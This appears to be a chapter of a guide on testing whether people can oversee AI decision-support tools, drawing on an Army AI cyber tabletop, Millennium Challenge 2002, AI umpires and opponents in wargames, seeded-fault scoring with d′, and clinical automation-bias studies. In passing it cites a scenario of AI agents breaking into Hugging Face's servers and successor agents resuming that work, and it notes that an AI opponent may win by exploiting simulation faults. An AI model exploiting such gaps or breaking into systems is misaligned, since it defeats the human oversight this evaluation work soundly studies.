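The US Army held a much shorter event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior cybersecurity executives met Army and Department of War leaders for half a day. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, helped design and moderate the discussion.

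It was the second such event. The first, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to Project ARIA, an Army programme to adopt AI faster in areas such as budgeting and supply chains.

The April scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. Participants had to identify existing AI capabilities that would help the defenders. They discussed how to develop AI agents for cyber defence, how to protect a mix of old and new networks, and which policies might hold back adoption.

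Few results have been published. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product, but the U.S. Army's account does not list them. The Army hopes to start piloting promising capabilities within 30 to 90 days and to give the resulting tools to operational units shortly afterwards.

The Army wanted to speed up adoption, so it made sense to invite executives who know what their companies can already supply. The event provides little evidence about oversight, because the people who would supervise the agents on a night shift were not its main participants and several of the companies sell the kind of products under discussion. The Army also has not published which answer each possible outcome would support, so the event looks like an exploration in McCue's terms.

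The schedule is more worrying than the format. Starting a pilot 30 days after a discussion leaves less time than an organisation following the cyber tabletop method would normally take to prepare. The pilots could supply the missing evidence, but only if they measure both how well the agents defend the network and how well defenders supervise the agents.

### What half a day of discussion can reveal about oversight

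A discussion is a good place to compare decision-rights tables that participants filled in separately. If the duty officer, the officer's commander and the tool's administrator disagree about who may switch the tool off at three in the morning, the headquarters has found a serious problem without building anything. Participants may also discover that nobody has the authority to recall a helicopter after take-off, or that the only person who can restore the old planning method works office hours. This works only if the participants include those who would be on shift.

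Discussion is much weaker evidence of what people will do. A duty officer may sincerely say, "I would check the landing site every time", and then stop checking after 40 correct proposals in a row. A tabletop facilitator also has to describe a problem before participants can discuss it. Once they hear that the weather feed has stopped, nobody can find out whether they would have noticed on their own.

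Timing is similarly hard to test in a tabletop. Eubank said after the Army's event that leaders have to work out the difference between human, machine and organisational speed. Participants can agree in discussion that this matters, but finding out whether an officer can stop a bad flight within the intervention window requires timing the officer while they do the rest of their job. A tabletop can therefore show that an oversight arrangement is flawed in design, but if participants find no fault, the headquarters still has to test it.

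### Campaigns of linked experiments

Kass's remedy for the weaknesses of single events is a campaign, a set of experiments in which each one makes up for what another lacks. For the helicopter tool, it might run as follows:

1. In a tabletop, the staff find that nobody has decided who may divert a helicopter in flight, and the commander settles it.
2. A simulation without people estimates the number of requests per hour at which an officer would fall behind.
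3. Twelve duty officers work at that rate in a simulator, with seeded faults, once with the tool and once with the planner. Half of them start with the tool and half with the planner.
4. An ordinary officer uses the tool during a field exercise, and observers watch for behaviour that did not appear in the simulator.
5. Analysts put the review times and error rates they have measured into the computer model and run it again.

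The last three steps resemble what Kass calls model-exercise-model. Experimenters use a simulation to find the most promising set-up and the moments worth watching, then hold one large exercise, and then adjust the simulation to match what happened. They can then use it to explore choices the players did not make.

Kass advises giving a new capability its best chance in the large exercise, since one that fails in a favourable scenario will most likely fail in others too. This is a sensible way to find out whether a capability is useful, but a claim about oversight needs to be tested in unfavourable conditions. An officer who catches every error on a quiet day may still miss many on a busy night, so the headquarters should choose the conditions in which, judging by the simulation, the officer is most likely to lose control.

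Kass would rather let some poor ideas through the first experiments than reject a good one too soon, because later, more realistic experiments can weed out the poor ones. This works only if those later experiments take place before the organisation starts to rely on the tool.

McCue describes a similar policy at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. The laboratory used a wargame to identify questions, then examined one technology at a time in small technical trials, typically with about a dozen people for a few days. Larger experiments added an opposing force and gave the players some freedom to make their own decisions. They ranged from a few dozen Marines for a few days to well over a hundred, with as many civilians, for a month. The final event involved at least a whole company of ground troops. McCue expected each stage to expose flaws in the question, so experimenters would have to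 revise it as they went.

In practice, events are often poorly connected. Miller (2025), an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, complains in *Then What?* that the people who will use a new technology often receive disconnected results or are not fully informed. Miller wants every event to collect information about training, organisation and doctrine as well as performance. An experimental rifle scope, for example, solved real problems but needed batteries, which riflemen would have had to carry to use their rifles. Miller also cites a 2018 study by Dougherty of 17 technologies that changed warfare, all of which needed changes in areas such as training, organisation and doctrine before they became useful. For the helicopter tool, such a change might be adding a second officer on night shifts.

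Software updates can also break the links. Kass recommends keeping the configuration fixed during an experiment, because if a system improves between trials, the effect of the update can be mistaken for the effect of the system itself. Over a campaign of several months, a supplier may replace the tool's AI model more than once. The headquarters has to either freeze the version or repeat enough of the earlier work to show that its results still hold.

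Someone must also judge what the different kinds of evidence show together, and *Meta-Synthesis Framework to Understand Results across Defense Experiments, Studies, and Wargames* (Wong, Denny and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework for doing so. Averaging the results would make little sense. If officers catch 92 per cent of errors in the simulator but only a third in the field, the field result is a reason to ask what the simulator left out.

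### Experiments inside training exercises

Field experiments are expensive, which makes it attractive to run them inside training exercises that are already planned. In 2019 the US Army combined an experiment with 17 objectives, Cyber Blitz 19, and a training exercise with Japanese forces, Orient Shield 19. In *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)*, Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman (2021) describe what went wrong and what they would change.

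Much of the difficulty arose because experimenters and commanders defined success differently. Vogt and colleagues describe the experimenters' attitude as "safe to fail" and the commanders' as "must not fail". Experimenters expect some things to fail and want to see how. A commander in a training exercise is preparing a unit to fight at short notice, so failure looks like poor preparation.

Experimenters and trainers would handle a mistake differently. Suppose the duty officer approves a flight to a closed landing site. The experimenters would like to let the mistake run its course, then reset the scenario and see whether another officer makes it too. The trainers would rather correct it and move on, because troops gain little from stopping and starting again. During the 2019 event, staff from both sides met twice a day to coordinate. When the unit in training did not take an action that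 the experiment needed, the experimenters had to prompt it again. Such prompts are risky in a test of oversight because they may point out what the officer should have noticed unaided.

The experimenters also had to assemble much of the unit they were studying, a new formation for intelligence, cyber, electronic warfare and space operations. It had about half its planned staff and almost none of its equipment, so the planners borrowed people and equipment from across the Army. The borrowing makes it harder to know whether a permanent crew would have performed the same way.

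The Army issued separate orders for the exercise and the experiment, without settling which took priority. Vogt and colleagues recommend a single order that sets the priority, a joint control team, full technical tests beforehand, and a written agreement on objectives between leaders of equal standing. They also want leaders to make it safe to fail. In his foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021), Admiral Tim Fraser, then vice chief of the defence staff, likewise accepts that experimentation will involve some failure.

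For the helicopter tool, the agreement would need to cover when the evaluators may introduce bad proposals, who may intervene before one causes real danger, and who sees each officer's score. If the scores go into the officers' performance reports, the officers have a strong reason to check every proposal twice during the exercise, and the headquarters will learn little about how they would use the tool afterwards.

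## Writing the scenario and judging the outcome

Scenario writers start from the claim being tested and work backwards to events that could prove it wrong, because a duty officer who receives only good proposals from a tool cannot show control over it.

### From a claim to a list of injects

Suppose the headquarters in the helicopter example claims that its duty officer will reject at least 90 per cent of the AI tool's bad proposals before take-off. The scenario writers first list the hazards that could make a proposal bad. A landing site may have closed, the weather data may be out of date, or the tool may have dropped an urgent request. For each hazard, they choose a decision whose result depends on whether the officer notices the hazard. For example, old weather data does no harm on a clear night, so the writers have to add fog.

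A single scenario is rarely enough. CCRP's *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), a guide from a US defence research programme, calls for a set of scenarios that let experimenters observe a range of values for whatever they are measuring. The headquarters might write scenarios for a quiet night, a busy night and a night with poor radio links.

The writers then put the injects on a timeline, which the US military calls a master scenario events list. Part of the list for one simulated night might look like this:

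| Time | Inject | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:10 | A notice closes a landing site, but the tool still proposes a 21:40 flight there | Reject the flight or let it go | When the officer opens the notice; when the officer answers the proposal |
| 22:05 | Fog forms and the weather feed freezes, with the time of its last update still on the screen | Trust the feed or ask for a forecast | Flights approved on old data; time of the first call to a forecaster |
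| 23:20 | A role-player phones as a brigade commander and demands a helicopter already assigned to a casualty | Refuse, agree or refer the call upwards | Who decides, and whether that person has the authority |
| 00:30 | The tool leaves an urgent request off its list | Look beyond the list or accept it | Whether and when the officer opens the full queue |

Without the last column, observers tend to write down impressions such as "seemed alert". Evaluators cannot compare these across twelve officers the way they can compare the minute each officer opened the closure notice.

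Before the exercise, someone who has not seen the list should check that an officer could pass. If the closure notice goes to a mailbox that the duty officer cannot open, the officer is certain to fail and gets the blame. The writers also need a plan for surprises. If an officer grounds every flight at 22:10 because of the fog, the 23:20 phone call becomes pointless, and the white cell has to drop it or push the officer back towards the script.

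### Free play and scripted play

In scripted play, the organisers fix the events and the opponent's moves in advance. For example, every officer learns at the same minute that the same landing site has closed, so evaluators can compare the results. The headquarters also knows when it will need real aircraft. However, a script tests only the failures its writers thought of.

In free play, an opposing team pursues its own goal by any means its side would have. It might discover that the tool always gives priority to a forged request in a general's name, a flaw no scriptwriter had considered. But no two games are alike, and the team may never attack the part of the system under test. It may also win in the first few days, with weeks of planned events remaining.

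### Millennium Challenge 2002

This happened to US Joint Forces Command, then responsible for developing new ways for the US armed services to fight together. Congress had ordered the command to hold the exercise, which took two years to prepare and cost $250 million, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews and the official report. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and combined live troops at nine sites with a simulation that linked 42 computer models. About 13,500 service members took part.

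The exercise tested Rapid Decisive Operations, a way to win in weeks a campaign that would normally take months. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists the ideas meant to make this possible. One was a standing headquarters team that could join a commander at short notice. Another, "effects-based operations", meant combining force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to produce a chosen effect. "Operational net assessment", an early attempt at large-scale decision support, was a database and method for analysing an enemy as a system so that staff could predict its reactions.

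Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led a Red team of 90 and played a rogue commander in a Gulf state in 2007. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, announced beforehand that the exercise was free play and that Red could win.

Van Riper explained his opening move in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a report that stayed secret until 2024. He decided to strike first because Blue had sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, his two attempts to open talks had failed, and the United States had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war. Because Blue could intercept electronic messages, he sent sensitive orders by courier, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. The day before the deadline he rehearsed over land with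 about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react.

When the fleet came within range, Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's ships. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper told Zenko that it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

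Blue had lost the fleet it needed for the invasion, but real troops were already waiting in North Carolina, California and off the coast of San Diego to practise it. Kernan told the white cell to refloat the ships. According to Van Riper, the white cell ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and based that number on the minimum fleet Blue needed to carry on. A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience had judged the losses to be far heavier. When someone found that a modelling fault had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the same officer removed every hit by those missiles, which saved one cruiser.

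The white cell also restricted what Red could do. The table lists the main restrictions in Van Riper's report and the organisers' reasons as he recorded them.

| When | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Red may not mine the sea or attack arriving ships | Blue could not yet revise its orders |
| 27 July | Red may not shoot down an aircraft supporting Blue's deployment | The computer running the deployment could not stop or change it |
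| 29 July | At night, Blue may start fighting on land but Red may not | Too few staff for full play around the clock |
| 29 July | The exercise director instructs Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff | Blue had not prepared the way for the live landings |
| 29 July and 1 August | Red may not use chemical weapons | Out of character for the Red commander; later, Blue's response would have been too highly classified |
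| 5 August | Red troops on two of four disputed islands surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four |
| 5–9 August | Organisers reveal the Red commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue's sensors could not find him |

According to Zenko, Red was also forbidden to fire on Blue's troop transports and had to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. Blue then achieved most of its objectives.

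### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Kernan and Cash, 2002). He had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. He thought Van Riper was judging an experiment as if it were an exercise.

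Kernan also pointed out that the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon, but the live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved its virtual ships to match. The organisers had also switched off the virtual ships' self-defence systems, which had been attacking civilian aircraft and shipping. The loss of 19 ships is therefore poor evidence of what such an attack would do to a real fleet. The naval officer's recount dealt with one flaw in the model, but the released text of Van Riper's report describes no correction for the ships' positions.

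Refloating the fleet was also defensible. Zenko told Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, that the live part could not have gone ahead realistically without it. The surrender of two islands is much harder to defend, because Blue's difficulty in taking them was a result of the experiment, and the organisers removed that result.

### Whether the exercise validated the concept

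Senior officials said at the time that the event had validated every major concept, while Van Riper considered the result "preordained" from at least 31 July and thought the event could be presented only as training. Joint Forces Command's final report, quoted by Zenko, conceded that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) calls the event a "poster child" for how not to run a wargame; Anderson had been on the Red team.

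The commanders' own account was more modest than the officials' statements. Kernan put only two of the four main concepts forward for approval, leaving out effects-based operations and operational net assessment. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff did not see the attack coming. Cash said Bell did have a sense of it, because he was constantly talking to other commanders over a new shared network, and what he heard did not match his staff's advice. For anyone testing decision support, the most useful finding of the exercise is probably that the commander doubted the product in front of him but did not act on that doubt in time.

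Whether scripting ruined a result depends on the claim being tested. Bell kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft while planning the landings, and a scripted enemy is enough to test whether that communications equipment works. Testing whether Rapid Decisive Operations would beat an enemy who adapts requires an enemy who is allowed to adapt, and after 29 July there was none. The organisers could have played the simulated war to its end first, recorded the result, and then staged the landings separately. Kernan said afterwards that he would rather test concepts in simulation, where experimenters can stop, reset and try again.

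### Adjudication by a white cell

Someone has to rule on what each move achieves, whether or not play is free. Prussian officers of the 1820s used tables and dice in their Kriegsspiel, or war game, but by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the modern methods, which it takes from a US Naval War College handbook. Umpires decide outcomes by fixed rules and data in rigid adjudication, and by professional judgement in free adjudication. In semi-rigid adjudication, the lead umpire may change the result the rules produce. Umpires can also rule in private or in front of the players.

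Rigid rules apply equally to everyone but work badly in situations the rule-writers did not foresee. Letting umpires use their own judgement works better in those situations, but it gives them great power over the result. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, whom Epstein cites, argues that umpires are the dominant players in a game and that analysts should study their behaviour as they study the players'. Common safeguards are to record the reason for every ruling, rotate the umpires, and let a panel decide.

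In the helicopter exercise, the log shows whether the officer approved a flight to the closed site, but the white cell has to judge whether the pilot would have spotted the problem and turned back. If it usually rules that the pilot would have, bad approvals will look harmless, so evaluators should report the approvals and the judged consequences separately. When organisers overrule a result only to stay on schedule, they should log the change as a reset and keep the original result.

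### AI as the umpire

AI systems can now umpire exercises, and Epstein tested how much their rulings vary. The test used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, an umpire set a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determined the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and the dice rolls fixed and changed only the umpire.

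In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

The same AI umpire often disagreed with itself when Epstein ran it again:

| Outcomes that changed | Semi-rigid | Free |
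|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5, run again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 swapped for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

The gap between the methods is strikingly large, even though some gap was inevitable because a rulebook number constrains an umpire's rulings. Under free adjudication, running the same umpire twice changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's model. The difference was only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that.

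Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI umpires passed 279 actions and the rulebook passed 271, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Each panel member could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel's rulings were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's when its members were more divided.

How much a conclusion changes when the umpire is replaced or rerun depends on how many rulings it rests on. One of the exercise's published findings, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every umpire's first run, and one repeat run lowered the count to eight. Another finding, that the next generation of agents resumed their predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel,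 and the count changed every time Epstein reran an umpire.

Epstein measured consistency rather than accuracy, because there were no correct rulings to compare with and no human umpires judged the same actions. The data come from a single exercise with scripted players. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, so changes to the AI models may explain some of the differences. Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which built the exercise software and published the original findings, and acknowledges in the paper that the project was auditing its own engine. An outside group should replicate the study for that reason, although the results were unfavorable to the product.

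An organisation that uses an AI umpire can copy the easiest parts of the method by starting from written rules, letting the umpire depart from them only within limits and with a stated reason, and running the umpire twice on the same log. It should also count the rulings behind each conclusion. If the conclusion that "the officer kept control" depends on three rulings, people should review all three.

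### AI as the opponent

The US armed forces are also starting to use AI to play the enemy. The Marine Corps tournament mentioned earlier was due to begin on 1 December 2026 and run until April 2027, so it has no results yet. According to Harper, its AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot and uses game theory to adapt its plans during play instead of following a script. Afterwards, players can ask a language model about their game. In late 2025 the Air Force asked industry for systems in which AI agents could represent "every entity" in a wargame, as Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

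An adaptive AI opponent could greatly reduce the staff needed for free play. Van Riper's team of 90 played one campaign, while software could repeat that campaign hundreds of times against different crews and try something new each time. But it may win by exploiting faults in the simulation, such as a fleet placed too close to shore, so people still have to check whether each successful attack would work in reality. An opponent built to win battles may also do little to test oversight, so for the helicopter tool, its goal should be to get a bad flight past the duty officer.

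A more serious problem arises when the system under test is also an AI. If the adviser and the opponent use the same model, the opponent may never try the attacks that the adviser fails to foresee. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's Studies and Analysis division, said in November 2026 that the service plans to use the same tools for both sides. He also warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

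Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and the adviser overlooks ten of them. An independent opponent that picks 20 different attacks at random has about a 90 per cent chance of trying at least one of the ten. An opponent that overlooks the same ten will never try them, however many games it plays, so the adviser will look better than it is. People make a similar mistake. In 2002 the white cell assumed that Red would switch to phones once Blue had destroyed its other communications, and changed its mind only after detailed briefings on Van Riper's methods.

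Using the same model as umpire makes matters worse, because research cited by Epstein found that AI judges tend to favour their own text. Organisers can reduce these risks by using models from different developers for the adviser, the opponent and the umpire, although models trained on similar data may still share blind spots. They should also have a human team play Red in some of the games. If the human team keeps finding attacks that the AI opponent missed, the adviser's record against that opponent is weak evidence of how it would do against a real enemy.

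## Measuring whether people catch the system's errors

When a scenario contains bad proposals, evaluators must score how well people catch them. The share of proposals that people approve is a poor measure of oversight, though it is the easiest to collect because the log already contains it. Suppose three duty officers each review 100 helicopter proposals from the AI tool, and evaluators have planted faults in 20 of them.

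| Officer | Faulty proposals rejected (of 20) | Sound proposals rejected (of 80) | Approval rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 80% | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 80% | 0 |
| C | 19 | 31 | 50% | 1.9 |

A and B have the same approval rate, but A catches four out of five faults while B does no better than chance. C catches the most faults but also rejects 31 usable flights, which a headquarters probably wouldn't tolerate for long.

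The rate at which officers agree with the system is also a weak measure of whether they catch its errors. If the system is right 99 times in 100, an officer who approves everything unread will be right just as often. High agreement could mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it, and evaluators can't tell which unless they know which proposals were wrong.

### How to plant a fault

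The seeded-fault method has seven steps:

1. Choose the faults from a list of hazards. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards when they assessed an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
2. Write each fault so that the reviewer could find it with the information available, and write a sound version of the same proposal.
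3. Ask experts who will not take part to sort the faulty versions from the sound ones. If they disagree about a case, drop it or rewrite it.
4. Mix the two kinds in an unpredictable order, and give different reviewers different versions, so that the hardest case does not always carry the fault.
5. Decide what counts as a catch. A rejection does, but a call to a senior colleague is less clear.
6. Make sure that a missed fault cannot hurt anyone. In live work, this means withdrawing the planted proposal before anyone acts on it.
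7. Record each answer and how long it took, and tell the participants afterwards what was planted.

The faults should include things the system leaves out. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. An officer commits the first kind by approving a flight to a closed landing site on the tool's advice, and the second by not noticing that the tool has dropped an urgent request. Omissions are harder to score because nothing prompts the officer to respond, so evaluators need to set a deadline, such as ten minutes to find the dropped request.

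### Hits, false alarms and d′

When a reviewer rejects a faulty proposal, evaluators count a hit, and when the reviewer approves one, they count a miss. Rejecting a sound proposal is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines them:

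d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Officer A has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every proposal arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty proposals arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects any proposal whose suspicion level exceeds a personal threshold. Because d′ measures the distance between the average suspicion levels for faulty and sound proposals, it does not in principle depend on the threshold. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. With a threshold halfway between the averages, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent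 hits and 31 per cent false alarms, and a d′ of 2 gives 84 and 16 per cent.

Measuring sensitivity separately from the threshold helps an organisation choose a remedy. If officers can't tell good flights from bad ones, they may need better information or more time. If they can tell but still approve too many bad flights, a better screen may not help. They may be approving doubtful flights because their commander complains about every delay, in which case headquarters should take this up with the commander.

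The formula doesn't work for a perfect score because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent. Analysts commonly add half a rejection to each count and one proposal to each total. Twenty hits out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 per cent.

### Intensive-care doctors at Imperial College

One of the most realistic published tests of this kind took place in a simulated intensive-care ward at Imperial College London. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors had a mannequin to examine, a bedside chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by one of the experimenters.

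For each patient, the doctor first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, with four kinds of explanation. The doctor could revise their doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the AI's recommendation.

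The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues add in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that the team had tested the cases on other doctors beforehand, with 93 per cent agreement on which recommendations were safe.

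The headline result is that doctors rejected 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Pooling all the doctors gives:

d′ = z(0.92) − z(0.29) = 1.41 − (−0.55) ≈ 2.0

This estimate is too high because the 92 per cent includes requests for a senior opinion as well as outright stops, while the 29 per cent includes only outright stops. Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations outright (about 63 of 76), and using that figure instead of the 92 per cent gives a d′ of about 1.5.

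Evaluators could reasonably count a request for help as a catch, but they would then have to count requests after safe advice as false alarms. Doctors asked for help after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations and stopped 29 per cent. The combined false-alarm rate is therefore between 36 and 65 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and d′ is between 1.0 and 1.8. A ward that relied on this oversight would need enough senior doctors to answer all those requests.

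Pooling also hides differences between people. Suppose every doctor has a d′ of 2, but half are suspicious (98 per cent hits, 50 per cent false alarms) and half are trusting (50 per cent hits, 2 per cent false alarms). The pooled rates are 74 and 26 per cent, which give a d′ of only 1.3. This understates every doctor's ability and hides the fact that the trusting doctors miss half the faults. Festor and colleagues could not have estimated d′ for individuals, because each doctor saw only two unsafe cases. But they found that junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent), so a ward might get different results at night if no senior doctor is free.

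Some of the false alarms, in which a doctor stopped a "safe" recommendation, may have been justified. Medicine has no agreed correct dose in these cases, and the doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely.

The catch rate is probably higher than it would be on a real ward. One recommendation in three was unsafe, the errors were extreme, and nobody was in a hurry. The researchers had also told the doctors that the system had done well on past data but had never been tested in live use. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious definition of "unsafe" could inflate the share that doctors stopped. Even so, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse also followed a script to try to persuade the doctor to accept the recommendation, and two junior doctors who had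 stopped the unsafe dose changed their minds and let it through.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Their gaze settled on the AI screen about 960 times on average after an unsafe recommendation and 700 times after a safe one. But they did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more than usual, so they seem to have noticed something odd without checking the evidence to find out why.

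Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations helped doctors recognise unsafe advice, as they are supposed to. Each explanation drew an average of 94 glances in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a real effect, and the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they may have contained little that would expose an error. The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, with an average score of 3.2 out of 4, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. An organisation that evaluates explanations by asking users whether they like them could easily be misled.

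### When good judgement gives way to bad advice

Nurses and nursing students did much worse in a larger study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, which appeared in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). In a method they call Joint Activity Testing, the three test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and report the results separately.

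Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten patients on a remote monitoring display and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good reviewer would give high scores to patients heading for an emergency and low scores to the rest. Participants worked without AI help, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's data, or with both.

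*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The scale measures how well participants separated emergencies from other patients, so a fall of more than 100 per cent means that they rated emergencies below other patients. For example, if someone rates emergencies five points higher than other patients without AI, a fall of 120 per cent would leave them rating emergencies one point lower.

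An average would hide the cases in which a tool worsens performance. Suppose a tool improves performance by 60 per cent in nine cases out of ten and worsens it by 110 per cent in the tenth. Performance rises by 43 per cent on average, and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool.

People working without AI found many of the algorithm's hardest cases easy, so the participants did not lack the necessary knowledge. Adding notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes highlighted data that did not support it. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods think this happened because the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, not because they were lazy or consciously chose to let the AI decide.

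This is automation bias. The word "over-reliance" understates the problem, because a reviewer whose view of the evidence has already shifted may try hard and still reach the wrong answer. Automation bias can also affect whole teams. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews tended to follow them, and they talked to one another less before deciding than crews with paper checklists did. A second person is therefore a safeguard only if the two still discuss the evidence before deciding.

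The Imperial doctors did much better than the nursing students. They were more experienced and faced more extreme errors, but the order of events may also have mattered. The doctors examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation, while the nursing students saw the prediction alongside the data. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which people deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first. Physicians did so too, especially when they first read an explanation written by a language model.

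Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first is therefore a promising safeguard, though busy reviewers may not have time for it. If evaluators add this step only to collect better data, they may overestimate how well reviewers will oversee the system once it goes into service without the step.

### Errors that experience should have revealed

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people learn that a system is wrong after seeing enough bad results. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half not very sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

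| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for the "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating for the "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
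| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians rated it moderately effective and thought it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

Following the labels helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm them. On average, a physician in the second experiment gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 recovered. The physician treated only 11 of the others, and about eight recovered. Anyone counting only recoveries would conclude that the drug worked better in the first group. To test that conclusion, the physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the "highly sensitive" group had only about seven untreated patients.

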